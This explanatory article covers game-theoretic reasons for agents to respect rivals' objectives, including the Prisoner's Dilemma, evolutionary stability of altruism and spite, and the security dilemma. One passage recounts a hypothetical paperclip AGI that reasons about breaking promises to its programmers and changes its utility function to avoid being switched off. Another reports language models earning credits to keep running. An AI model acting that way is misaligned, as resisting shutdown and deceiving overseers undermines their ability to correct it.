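# Respecting other agents' objectives as a strategy for cooperation: compromise, threat reduction and their limits

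## What it means to respect another agent's objective

People, firms, states and computer programs often pursue different objectives, and what one of them does usually helps or hinders the others. An agent can ignore the others' objectives, work against them, or respect them by giving them some weight in its own choices. Moral philosophers ask whether agents ought to respect others' objectives. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help answer the narrower question of whether an agent can get more of what it wants by giving weight to what its rivals want.

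Spending effort on a rival's goal may help an agent achieve its own, because rivals respond to how the agent treats them. A rival that expects consideration has less reason to resist and more reason to help, and that help may be worth more than the effort diverted from the agent's own goal.

An agent's objective is whatever it tries to bring about. Economists write it as a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Designers of learning agents write it as a reward function, which scores what the agent does as it learns. The objective need not be selfish. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two charitable funds, each with $10,000 left to give away. Both funds gain 2 units of utility from every dollar that either gives to fighting global warming. Each gains 3 units from every dollar it spends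 on cleaning the streets of its own town, and we may assume it gains nothing from clean streets in the other town. The funds are still rivals, because each would like the other's money to go to the climate while its own goes to the streets. A game theorist would call both funds egoists if neither gave any weight to the other's objective, however generous their own objectives were.

The funds are playing a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. If their interests agreed completely, whatever helped one player would help all, and respecting another's objective would be redundant. In a game of pure conflict, such as chess, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so respect only helps the opponent at one's own expense. Most situations fall between these extremes. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) cites a taxonomy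 of the simplest games, which have two players with two moves each. There are 144 such games, distinguished by how the players rank the four outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player nearly always creates more, if only because two of the three can combine against the other. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), which presents a platform for training learning agents in mixed-motive settings, lists supply chains, joint ventures and licensing arrangements among the economic examples.

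### How two egoists lose

Suppose each fund decides alone. Counting in tens of thousands of units, both get 4 if both give to the climate and 3 if both clean their streets. If only one gives to the climate, it gets 2 and the other gets 5, of which 3 comes from its own streets and 2 from the first fund's gift. Subtracting 1 from every figure changes nobody's preferences and gives the Prisoner's Dilemma, where "cooperate" means giving to the climate and "defect" means spending at home. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

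| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The payoffs have traditional names: the temptation (4) for defecting on a cooperator, the reward (3) for mutual cooperation, the punishment (2) for mutual defection and the sucker's payoff (1) for cooperating alone. Any four numbers in the same descending order also make a prisoner's dilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains. The game's name comes from a story that the mathematician Albert Tucker devised for an audience of psychologists, in which a prosecutor separately tempts two accomplices to confess.

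If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Defection is A's dominant move because it earns one unit more in either case, and A can work this out without knowing B's payoffs. B is in the same position, so both defect and each gets 2, when each could have had 3. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) distinguishes two motives for defecting, greed (preferring 4 to 3) and fear (preferring 2 to 1). Reassurance addresses only fear, since an agent that is certain its rival will cooperate still has the greedy reason to defect.

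Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. In symbols, the strategies s\* form an equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative strategy s_i,

u_i(s_i\*, s_−i\*) ≥ u_i(s_i, s_−i\*),

where u_i is agent i's utility and s_−i\* stands for what all the others do. Mutual defection is also the only cell that is not Pareto-optimal. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no alternative would make one agent better off without making another worse off, and mutual cooperation makes both better off than mutual defection. The two lopsided cells pass the test, so Pareto-optimality is no guarantee of fairness.

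The loss comes from externalities, the effects of one agent's action on another's payoff. Whatever B does, A's switch from defection to cooperation lowers A's payoff by 1 and raises B's by 2. An egoist considers only its own payoff, so it defects. When both agents defect, each keeps the 1 it would have given up by cooperating but misses the 2 it would have gained from the other's cooperation.

Agents with nearly the same objective still need to respect each other's, because the small part they do not share can lead to a bad outcome for both if neither gives it any weight. Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which two AI agents each choose a quality, from 0 to 7, for their part of a service that is only as good as its worse part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the whole service, plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower figure, or 2 each for a tie. If both choose 7, both get 9.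 But either could get 10 by dropping to 6, the other would then do better at 5, and so on down. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives each a payoff of 2. This remains the only equilibrium even if more quality levels are added, which can make the two objectives as close to identical as one likes.

### Weight, limit and agreement

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated workshop in which an agent takes a tool from the shared toolshed and keeps it for its entire shift, long after it has stopped needing it. The agent isn't trying to harm the others, but its objective leaves them out, so they have to wait. It could respect their objectives by giving them weight in its own decisions, by accepting limits on its actions, or by reaching an agreement with them. These approaches differ in how much the agent gives up and in what they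 protect.

Respect by weight puts the other's payoff into the agent's own utility. In Baumann's notation, agent 1 maximises

V₁ + α·V₂

instead of V₁ alone. The weight α is 0 for an egoist and 1 for an agent with equal concern for both; below 0 it expresses spite. A worker with a weight of one half walks the tool back whenever the walk costs it less than half of what the others gain. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues build agents along these lines, with a separate "caring coefficient" for each party, so that a designer can make an agent care more about some of its neighbours than about others.

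The formula requires a common scale for the two agents' payoffs, which utility theory does not ordinarily supply. If someone rewrites B's payoffs in units half the size, the same α expresses twice as much concern for B. The dilemma itself does not require a common scale, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because each player need only rank the outcomes for itself.

Respect by limit means not leaving the other worse off than some baseline, with no duty to do more. The worker puts the tool back so that nobody has to wait for it, but does not sharpen it for others. One of the reward functions in *Be Considerate* sets such a limit with the term min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where V is another agent's expected future reward, s₀ is the state of the world at the start and s′ is the state in which the acting agent leaves it. The acting agent loses reward if it reduces V below its starting value,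 but gains nothing from this term for raising V above that value. The limit is soft because a large enough gain for the acting agent itself can still outweigh the penalty.

A hard limit sets a floor below which no individual may fall. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that, for linear limits, the best choice under such a floor is also the best choice for some weighted sum of everyone's welfare, with extra weight on those who need protection. Limits and weights are therefore more closely related than they seem. However, the extra weight depends on the circumstances rather than being a fixed trait of the agent, and it is zero when nobody is near the floor.

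What the limit permits depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the baseline is 2, the payoff each agent gets from mutual defection in the table. An agent that can see its rival's move must then cooperate with a cooperator, because defecting would leave the rival with 1, but it may defect against a defector. An agent that gives its rival's payoff a weight of 1 cooperates with both. Against a defector, it counts 1 + 4 = 5 for cooperating and 2 + 2 = 4 for defecting. The limit therefore allows self-defence that a high weight rules out. This advantage disappears if the agents move at the same time, because only cooperation then guarantees the rival at least 2.

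Respect by agreement leaves each agent's objective unchanged but limits what the agent does to pursue it. The workers agree on a rota for the tool and keep to it. In the early 1980s, researchers in distributed artificial intelligence, who built systems of several cooperating programs, assumed that the programs' goals were identical or at least did not conflict. Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) named this the benevolent agent assumption and dropped it in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, an early starting point for AI research on conflicting objectives. Their examples were automated secretaries arranging a meeting for owners with different wishes, and autonomous military vehicles from two allied armies. They observed that even enemy vehicles may both gain by avoiding combat for a time.

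In this model, each agent chooses a fallback move and submits an offer group, a list of the joint outcomes it would accept. The agents must carry out an outcome that appears on every list, and a fair arbiter picks one if there are several. If there are none, each agent plays its fallback move.

The Prisoner's Dilemma then comes out differently. A can safely list its favourite outcome, in which it defects and B cooperates. It leaves out the outcome in which it cooperates and B defects, and it can leave out mutual defection because both agents prefer mutual cooperation. A knows that a rational B will not accept A's favourite, so A loses nothing by adding mutual cooperation to its list. B reasons the same way. The two lists overlap only in mutual cooperation, and each agent gets 3.

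Both agents in this result are still egoists. They cooperate because they are compelled to keep the deal; otherwise, each would sign it and then defect. It also helps that only one deal is available. In the game of Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way, Rosenschein and Genesereth found that an agent expecting its rival to settle for little does best to offer only its own favourite outcome. If both do that, there is no deal. When several compromises are acceptable, agents can choose among them with a bargaining solution, a rule that picks one of the outcomes that leave all sides better off than disagreement.

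Cooperative AI, the field that Dafoe and colleagues mapped out in 2020, addresses the wider problem for machines that learn. It studies how people and machines can improve their joint welfare, taking their fundamental preferences as given. Dafoe and colleagues thought the problem was neglected. By their count, 10 to 15 per cent of machine-learning papers' citations to multi-agent research were to work on games of pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics. They distinguish the perspective of a planner, who wants a whole population to do well, from that of an individual pursuing its own goals among others. In the table, a planner favours mutual cooperation because the payoffs add up to 6, while an individual is concerned with whether it will get its own 3.

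### Paying by the original objective

An agent may respect another's objective because it values the other's success for its own sake, which is altruism, or because respect brings it better treatment. The two motives can produce the same behavior, but Perrault and Wilder (2026) explain in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* when it should differ. An agent that helps a copy of itself out of concern for the group should keep helping when the copy's reward conflicts with its own, while one that helps because the copy shares its goals should stop.

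Perrault and Wilder looked for such differences in language models that had to earn credits to stay running and could divide credits or pleasant tasks with another model. When they told OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 that future counterparts would see its choices, it became more generous with credits, which suggests concern for its reputation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 already valued the other model's credits as highly as its own, and publicity generally made little difference. Small changes in framing can shift these dispositions a great deal, so the results are more useful for learning how to tell the motives apart than for predicting what either model will do elsewhere.

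The distinction also determines how to measure an agent's success. The measure has to be its original objective, the one it had before it gave any weight to anyone else's. Otherwise, any agent could succeed by learning to like whatever happened to it. When the agent with a weight of 1 meets a defector, it gets 5 by its new utility function, where defecting would have brought 4. By its original objective, it gets only 1, one less than it would have got as an egoist. If both agents adopt a weight of 1, each gets 3 by its original objective, one more than if both were egoists.

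In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), Willis, Du and colleagues apply a similar standard to learning agents. Designers often add a term for other agents' welfare to an agent's reward, but Willis and colleagues object that a self-interested agent may have no good reason to accept this. They prefer contracts in which agents give one another a share of their future rewards, because an agent that gives others a stake in its success can gain more than it gives away.

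Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe an extreme case in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. An artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, has the sole goal of making paperclips, and its programmers are likely to switch it off. It could promise to care about their welfare, but it would break the promise once it was safe, and they would probably know that. So it rewrites its utility function to give their desires equal weight with paperclips, because it expects to make more paperclips this way. They argue that such a change normally makes sense only if the machine expects to do better by its old function, cares how others will treat it, and has a utility function that others can at least partly observe.

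Later in the story, the machine becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but it no longer wants to. By its original objective, forgoing those paperclips is a loss caused by respect, to be weighed against all the paperclips it could not have made if the programmers had switched it off.

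## When caring about a rival's payoff serves one's own goals

The paperclip machine rewrote its utility function because it expected the change to better serve its original one. Economists have studied the same idea in games simple enough to solve exactly. Their models separate the payoff an agent collects, which is its original objective, from the utility function it maximises when it acts. Agents whose utility functions earn them high payoffs reproduce or are imitated, so they become more common, while the others become rarer. Economists call this the indirect evolutionary approach because selection changes what agents do only by changing what they want.

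### The externality game

Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, used this approach to find out whether altruists can hold their own among egoists. In their game, two agents each choose a number, a, which can stand for effort or investment. Agent i's payoff is

u_i = a_i(κa_j + m − a_i).

The positive constant m makes effort worthwhile, and the −a_i in the bracket gives it diminishing returns. κ (kappa) measures the externality. Each agent's effort makes the other's more productive when κ is positive, as between partners in a joint venture, and less productive when κ is negative, as between two firms whose output drives down the price for both.

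Each agent maximises u_i + α_i·u_j, and each knows the other's weight. To find agent i's best response, hold a_j fixed and consider a little more effort. It changes u_i at the rate κa_j + m − 2a_i, and it changes u_j at the rate κa_j. The agent should stop where κa_j + m − 2a_i + α_iκa_j equals zero, which gives

a_i = [m + κ(1 + α_i)a_j] / 2.

Agent j's best response has the same form. Solving the two equations together gives the equilibrium effort:

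a_i = m[2 + κ(1 + α_i)] / [4 − κ²(1 + α_i)(1 + α_j)].

Now let m = 1 and κ = 1/2. The table gives the row agent's payoff, measured by its original objective u.

| | Rival's weight 0 | Rival's weight 1/3 | Rival's weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own weight 0** | 0.444 | 0.465 | 0.510 |
| **Own weight 1/3** | 0.446 | 0.469 | 0.520 |
| **Own weight 1** | 0.429 | 0.450 | 0.500 |

Two egoists each put in an effort of 0.667 and get 0.444. Two agents with full respect, each valuing the other's payoff as much as its own, put in 1 and get 0.5, the most each can get when both put in the same effort. An agent that shows full respect to an egoist gets only 0.429, less than the 0.444 it would get as an egoist itself, while its rival gets 0.510.

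An agent that gives its rival's payoff a weight of one third gets 0.446 against an egoist, slightly more than the 0.444 it would get as an egoist itself. The egoist gets more still, 0.465, but the weight can spread anyway in a large population of egoists. A rare agent with the weight nearly always meets an egoist and gets 0.446, while the egoists nearly always meet one another and get 0.444.

### Why a little respect pays and a lot does not

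The gain comes from the rival's reaction. An agent that puts a weight of one third on an egoist's payoff raises its effort from 0.667 to 0.727, which is more than its own payoff warrants. If the egoist kept its effort at 0.667, the agent would lose 0.0037. But the agent's extra effort makes the egoist's effort more productive, so the egoist raises its effort to 0.682 purely for its own benefit. That increase is worth 0.0055 to the agent, leaving it with a net gain of 0.0018.

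An agent with a weight of 1 raises its effort to 0.857. The gain from the egoist's reaction is now 0.0204, but the loss from overshooting has grown to 0.0363. The loss rises with the square of the overshoot, while the gain rises roughly in proportion to it.

The agents choose at the same time, so the egoist reacts to the effort it expects. An agent without the weight could announce an effort of 0.727, but the egoist would have no reason to believe it, because such an agent would gain by going back to a lower effort. The weight removes that temptation, and so works as a commitment. (Concern for a rival can also weaken an agent's commitments, by making it reluctant to punish, but nobody punishes anybody in this game.)

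The same reasoning gives the best weight. For each unit by which agent i raises its effort, agent j raises its own by κ(1 + α_j)/2, the slope of its best response. Agent i gains κa_i from each unit of j's effort, so it should overshoot until the last unit costs it κa_i times that slope. A weight of α_i makes it overshoot until the last unit costs it α_iκa_j. The two conditions match when

α_i = [κ(1 + α_j)/2] · (a_i/a_j).

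Against an egoist, with κ = 1/2, the best weight is about 0.26. Any weight above about 0.52 earns less than egoism. Between two agents with the same weight, the efforts are equal and cancel out, leaving α = κ(1 + α)/2, or

α = κ/(2 − κ).

When κ is 1/2, this weight is one third. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton (2022), in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, credit the general result to Alex Possajennikov, who showed in 2000 that this weight is the game's only evolutionarily stable one. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare newcomer does better against it than it does against itself, and if any newcomer that does equally well against it does worse against other newcomers than the established strategy does. In a population with weights of one third, residents get 0.469 from one another, an egoist who enters gets 0.465, and an entrant with a weight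 of 1 gets 0.450.

A population with weights of 1 would be better off, with 0.5 each, but it would not last, because a newcomer with a weight of one third would get 0.520. If agents could choose only between these two weights, they would face a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0.520, 0.500, 0.469 and 0.450. Choosing how much respect to have therefore recreates the dilemma that respect was supposed to solve, although in a milder form, since the agents end up with 0.469 instead of 0.444. Stronger positive externalities make the loss larger, even though the stable weight approaches 1 as κ does. At κ = 0.9, the stable weight is 0.82 and the agents lose about a fifth of what full mutual respect would bring them, compared with about a sixteenth at κ = 1/2.

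In this game, more respect always helps a pair with equal weights, up to a weight of 1. But Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, found that in other games mutual altruism can lower everyone's material payoff when the equilibrium is unstable, meaning that small departures from it tend to grow.

### When spite pays instead

With κ = −1/2, the formula gives a stable weight of −0.2. The agents are now like the two firms that share a market, and each benefits from wanting the other to do badly. Two egoists produce 0.4 each and get 0.160. An agent with a weight of −0.2 produces 0.421 because it counts the harm to its rival as a small benefit. An egoistic rival anticipates this and cuts back to 0.395, which leaves the spiteful agent with 0.161 and the egoist with 0.156. When all agents are spiteful, each gets 0.156, less than the egoists got. Spite still persists because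 an egoist among spiteful agents gets very slightly less than they do.

Bester and Güth did not find this result because they did not allow weights below zero. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) recount in *The dynamic evolution of preferences* that, with negative externalities, Bester and Güth's model settled on egoism. Later models that allowed spite produced the single formula for both cases. Heifetz and colleagues also showed that any process that steadily rewards higher payoffs will bring the whole population to the weight κ/(2 − κ), provided that κ is between −0.4 and 0.5 but not 0, and that the starting population contains every weight from −1 to 1.

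In the externality game, κ determines both whether one agent's effort helps or harms the other and whether more effort by one makes the other want to do more or less. The game therefore can't settle whether respect serves an agent's own goals when agents help each other and spite does when they harm each other. Economists call actions strategic complements if more by one agent makes the other want to do more, and strategic substitutes if it makes the other want to do less.

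Heifetz and colleagues derived a rule for which disposition is stable. In a well-behaved symmetric game, the stable disposition has the same sign as the product of three terms: the externality, the degree to which the actions are complements, and the effect of the disposition on the agent's own action. For concern about a rival's payoff, the third term has the same sign as the externality, because a caring agent does more of what helps the rival and less of what harms it. The signs of these two terms therefore cancel, so respect is stable when actions are complements and spite is stable when they are substitutes. This fits Bester and Güth's summary of their result.

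Whether respecting a rival's objectives serves an agent's own goals depends on whether the agent's effort or restraint will prompt more of the same from the rival. Suppose two neighbours share a drainage ditch. Digging by either one helps both, so the externality is positive, but the more one digs, the less the other needs to, so their efforts are substitutes. If one neighbour is known to care about the other's garden, the other will leave the digging to him, and he ends up worse off for caring even though digging benefits both. Now suppose two firms are each harmed by the other's advertising and answer it with bigger campaigns of their own, which makes their spending strategic complements. A firm that visibly cares about its rival's profits will advertise less, the rival will then advertise less too, and both will save money.

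A population need not settle on one weight on rivals' payoffs. Konrad (2002), in *Altruism and Envy in Contests*, finds that a particular mixture of altruistic and envious agents is stable when they meet in contests. The two types, which he calls symbionts, do better than a population of narrowly rational agents would.

### Almost any distortion will do

*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proves that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting an agent's payoffs, some amount of the distortion benefits the agent if others can observe it. Selection on payoffs therefore won't produce a population of pure payoff-maximisers.

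The proof generalises the arithmetic above. Suppose agent i acquires a slight distortion of size τ. Its payoff changes at the rate

(∂u_i/∂a_i)·(da_i/dτ) + (∂u_i/∂a_j)·(da_j/dτ).

Here da_i/dτ and da_j/dτ are the changes in the two agents' equilibrium actions. The first product is the direct effect of agent i acting differently, which is zero because an egoist in equilibrium has chosen the action that maximizes its payoff. The second product is the indirect effect through the rival, which is almost never exactly zero. A small amount of the distortion raises agent i's payoff if this indirect effect is positive, and a small distortion in the opposite direction raises it if the effect is negative.

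The theorem guarantees that some distortion benefits an agent, but not that the distortion is respect. It may be spite, or it may have nothing to do with other agents' payoffs. Heifetz and colleagues show that overconfidence does well in the externality game whatever the sign of κ. With m = 1 and κ = 1/2, agents evolve to overestimate m by about 0.09, and each gets 0.463, most of what they would get from the stable level of respect. The rival responds to the effort it expects, whether that effort comes from kindness or from overestimating what effort achieves. For the same reason, an owner can gain by hiring a manager whose preferences differ from the owner's, provided the other side can see whom it is dealing with.

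The theorem also depends on actions that can vary smoothly. In a game with only a few separate moves, putting a slight weight on the rival's payoff may change nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section, cooperation costs an agent 1 and gives its rival 2, so the agent still defects at any weight below one half. A higher weight makes it cooperate, but an egoistic rival's best response is to defect whatever the agent does, so the agent's payoff falls from 2 to 1. Simple concern for the rival, however strong, therefore cannot raise the agent's payoff against an egoist in that game, even if the rival can see it.

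### If nobody can see the weight

All these gains require the rival to know something about the agent's preferences. Suppose a single agent with a weight of one third enters a population of egoists and none of them can tell. The egoists go on choosing 0.667, while the newcomer overshoots and gets 0.441 instead of 0.444.

Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, turned this into a general objection. They compared populations whose members can observe one another's preferences with those whose members cannot. When preferences are hidden, purely self-regarding preferences are globally stable in a large set of environments, according to the working-paper version, so selection leads back to them from any starting point. Ely and Yilankaya, in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, reached a similar conclusion about behaviour. If selection depends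 only on the payoffs of the actions agents choose, the population as a whole must end up playing a Nash equilibrium of the original game, whatever its members want. In the externality game this means an effort of 0.667 and a payoff of 0.444, as if everyone were an egoist.

Between complete secrecy and complete openness, agents can see each other's dispositions only some of the time. Heifetz and colleagues worked out what happens to overconfidence in this case. The stable overestimate falls from about 0.09 under complete openness to about 0.045 if agents can see dispositions in half of their encounters, and to about 0.009 if they can in a tenth. It reaches zero only when they never can. The quality of the information may matter more than how often it arrives. *A note on evolution of preferences* shows that if signals about an opponent's preferences are almost uninformative, every strict Nash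 equilibrium (one in which any player who deviates alone does worse) is evolutionarily stable, however frequent the signals are. Clear signals can upset such an equilibrium even if they are only occasional.

Respect can also survive when preferences are private if agents tend to meet their own kind, because an agent that mostly meets agents like itself gets back much of what it gives. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, assumed that preferences are private but that matching need not be random. The stable preferences combine selfishness with a kind of morality, in which an agent asks what its payoff would be if everyone acted as it does. The share of morality depends on how strongly agents tend to meet their own kind. If even a rare type met its own kind in one encounter out of three, the stable share would be one third. In the externality game with κ = 1/2, agents with these preferences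 would choose 0.75 and get 0.469, the same as agents with visible weights of one third.

*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that when agents can choose their partners, selection can favour two classes of preferences that combine selfishness with concern for efficiency. Agents with these preferences play efficiently together but protect themselves from exploitation. If preferences are hidden, only one of these classes keeps its advantage, and it includes a preference for one's own group, so the respect it produces for others' objectives is parochial.

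### Secret handshakes and stubborn agents

The stable weight of one third faces a different problem when agents can fully observe one another's preferences. The models that produce this weight allow agents to differ only in α. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2007 that if agents can have any utility function and can observe one another's, no inefficient population is stable.

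Their argument uses a device that the economist Arthur Robson had called the secret handshake. For a newcomer that is indifferent between all outcomes, any action is a best response. In a population with weights of one third, it can play 0.75 against the residents and get 0.469, the same as they get. When it recognises another newcomer, both play 1 and get 0.5. The newcomers never do worse than the residents and sometimes do better, so they spread. They can also invade a population of egoists or of spiteful agents. Only efficient outcomes survive, which favours cooperation, but the explanation for moderate respect no longer holds, and neither does the prediction of lasting spite.

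DiGiovanni and colleagues also object that a visible disposition benefits an agent because the rival adjusts to it, so the rival might do better to stop adjusting. Against a rival that always chooses 0.667, an agent that gives the rival's payoff a weight of one third gets only 0.441. The case for refusing to adjust is stronger when κ is negative, because a spiteful agent then gains by making a responsive egoist back down.

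They therefore added agents with fixed actions to the model. Such an agent announces one action and keeps to it against everyone, while the others still respond according to their weights. In a broad class of games that includes this one, no strategy is then evolutionarily stable in the full sense. Newcomers still can't outperform a population with the stable weight, but agents that always choose 0.75 can enter it, because they get exactly what the residents get, both from the residents and from one another. The population can therefore drift. A population that always chooses the egoists' effort of 0.667 is stable in the same limited sense. Egoistic behaviour and moderate respect are thus both possible outcomes, and the model no longer gives a reason to expect respect in particular.

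### The cost of treating every game separately

Taking the burden of thinking into account at first weakens the case for respect. An agent that works out a best response to each rival needs more computation than one that always does the same thing. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that if this extra computation carries any penalty, however small, only the fixed egoistic action is stable. Agents that always choose an effort of 0.75 can enter a population with weights of one third, because they get the same payoffs and avoid the penalty. Once fixed actions have taken over, any effort other than 0.667 can be displaced by a better one.

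This changes when agents play many different games. An agent that relies on fixed actions must learn a separate one for each game or use one that suits some games poorly, but an agent that puts a weight on the other player's payoff can work out what to do in every game from that one number. DiGiovanni and colleagues penalize every agent slightly for each number it carries, and penalize the calculating agents further for their calculations. They argue that if the penalty per number is high enough, a general disposition towards others will beat a set of fixed actions.

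They tested this in simulations with ten agents and two versions of the externality game. The agents started with random strategies. In each of 30 rounds, an agent usually switched to the best response to a randomly chosen member of the population, and occasionally to a random strategy. The payoff penalty for calculating was 0.00001.

In one set of runs, the agents spent half their time in a game with almost no externality and half in a game whose κ ranged from −0.9 to 0.9. With a penalty of 0.001 per number, the population nearly always settled on a shared weight. When κ was clearly different from zero, the weight had the same sign as κ and was larger in magnitude the further κ was from zero. When κ was between −0.1 and 0.1, the weight was about zero, and at −0.01 the agents used no weights and all took a single fixed action.

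Other runs mixed helpful and harmful games. When κ was 0.5 half the time and −0.5 the other half, the population became mildly altruistic. But when the helpful game had a κ of only 0.05 and the harmful one a κ of −0.75, spending about a tenth of the time in the harmful game was enough to make the agents spiteful in both, and more time in it made them hardly more spiteful. Similarly, a few strongly helpful encounters made agents altruistic in general. When an agent has a single disposition for all encounters, the ones with the highest stakes determine it.

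The effect on welfare depended on the share of games with negative externalities. Without a cost per number, most populations played the egoistic equilibrium and had nearly the lowest total payoffs in the runs. A cost of 0.0015 was enough to make every population adopt a weight on the rival's payoff. When nine in ten games had negative externalities, total payoffs were still nearly the lowest because the weight was spiteful. When seven in ten or fewer did, total payoffs were the highest in the runs, though at seven in ten the weight was so close to zero that this meant little.

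Penalising complexity also counters the secret handshake, in which a newcomer recognises its own kind and plays differently against everyone else. This requires a more complex strategy than a fixed habit or a simple weight. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, in a single game, such a newcomer cannot enter a population that always plays the egoistic equilibrium. Their argument that moderate respect is protected from such newcomers needs a similar result across many games, which they only conjecture.

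The reply is weakest on the size of the costs. DiGiovanni and colleagues set the cost per number close to the smallest value that reliably made weights win, and that value was at least a hundred times the cost of calculating. A cost of 0.0015 is also nearly as large as the 0.0018 that a weight of one third gains against an egoist when κ is 1/2. They acknowledge that the ratio may look unrealistic, but argue that an agent incurs the cost of being able to calculate only once, whereas it incurs the cost of learning and recognising a situation each time it meets a new one. This is plausible for animals and people, but nobody has measured it. They suggest that the same might apply to learning programs, since training often penalises complicated strategies. If so, they suggest, programs trained together could develop concern or spite towards one another without anyone intending it.

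### Nearly identical objectives

In the externality game, each agent cares only about its own payoff until it acquires a weight. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's example of the two-part service, known as the Traveler's Dilemma, the agents want almost the same thing from the start, yet the bonus of 4 for offering the lower quality lowers them both from 7 to 0. If the designers care only about the quality of the service, no outcome gives either agent a payoff more than 4 away from what the designers want, but the designers still end up with the worst service available. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms would also end up at 0 if they used only the learner's own payoff.

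The example doesn't include weights on the other agent's payoff, but they are easy to add. When both agents choose 7, an agent that drops to 6 gains 1 and lowers the other's payoff by 3, so a weight of at least one third is enough to deter it. If both agents have such a weight, 7 becomes an equilibrium. But for weights up to 1, both agents choosing the same lower quality is also an equilibrium, including 0, which was one already, so they still have to coordinate on 7.

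If only one agent gives weight to the other's payoff, a weight below 1 does not change the outcome. Suppose this respectful agent chooses 7 and its egoistic rival chooses 6. If the respectful agent moves down to 6, it gains 2 and the rival loses 2. It gives the rival's loss less weight than its own gain, so it moves. The egoist then goes to 5, and they descend to 0 just as two egoists would.

At a weight of 1, the agent no longer minds which of them gets the bonus. It can stay at a quality of 7, and the egoist's best reply is 6. The egoist then gets 10, and the respectful agent gets 6 by its original objective, three times what it would have got at the lowest quality. The respectful agent does have to choose a high quality, because a weight of 1 would also let it settle for a lower one. Full respect for an egoist was a serious mistake in the externality game, but here it can greatly benefit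 the respectful agent, because the egoist also wants a good service and has no reason to go lower once it has the bonus.

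## How respect can lower fear, pre-emption and costly races

In the externality game, respect worked by making the rival's effort more productive. Respect can also influence a rival that only wants an agent to leave it alone. Such a rival may arm itself, race for an advantage or strike first because it fears what the agent will do. Respect can reduce that fear and so weaken the rival's motives for all three.

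### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked why states that only want to keep what they have still get into arms races and wars. No higher authority protects them, so each must protect itself, and much of what makes one state safer makes others less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British saw it as a threat. They often overlooked that their own navy already threatened Germany's colonies and overseas trade.

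Jervis illustrates the problem with the Stag Hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if all of them stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, so none would leave if they were sure the others would stay. But a hunter who is unsure that the others will stay will chase a rabbit, and voicing that doubt gives the others a reason to leave too. Baumann identifies two motives for defecting, greed and fear, and only fear applies here.

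Fear can also keep decision-makers from considering peace. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway near the Persian-Afghan border, where Russia might build one too. The memorandum compared what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both did, but it did not mention the possibility that neither would. It favoured building, although two railways would cost Britain a good deal of money and leave it no better off.

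### A pre-emption game

The following game, with invented payoffs, illustrates how respect can reduce this kind of fear. Two agents, A and B, each choose to wait or strike without seeing the other's choice. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A strikes** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Peace is the best outcome for both, and the only reason for either to strike is that the other might. Suppose A thinks B will wait with probability p. A's expected payoff is 3p if it waits and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, if it strikes. An egoistic A therefore waits only if p is at least 1/2. If A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B will wait, A strikes, even though it would prefer peace.

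Now suppose A gives B's payoff a weight, here written w. Waiting is worth 3 + 3w to A if B waits and 2w if B strikes. Striking is worth 2 if B waits and 1 + w if B strikes. A waits if

p(3 + 3w) + (1 − p)·2w ≥ 2p + (1 − p)(1 + w),

which simplifies to

p ≥ (1 − w) / (2 + 2w).

The threshold falls from 1/2 for an egoist to 1/3 at a weight of 0.2 and 1/6 at a weight of 0.5. A weight of only 0.2 is therefore enough to make A wait when it believes there is a 40 per cent chance that B will wait.

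If B can see A's weight, B also becomes more willing to wait. Suppose B does not know how much A trusts it and considers every value of A's estimate p from 0 to 1 equally likely. B then expects an egoistic A to wait with probability 1/2, which is only just enough for B to wait as well. If A has a weight of 0.2, the probability rises to 2/3, and at a weight of 0.5 it rises to 5/6. Even an egoistic B then has a clear reason to wait, and if A can follow B's reasoning, it no longer has anything to fear.

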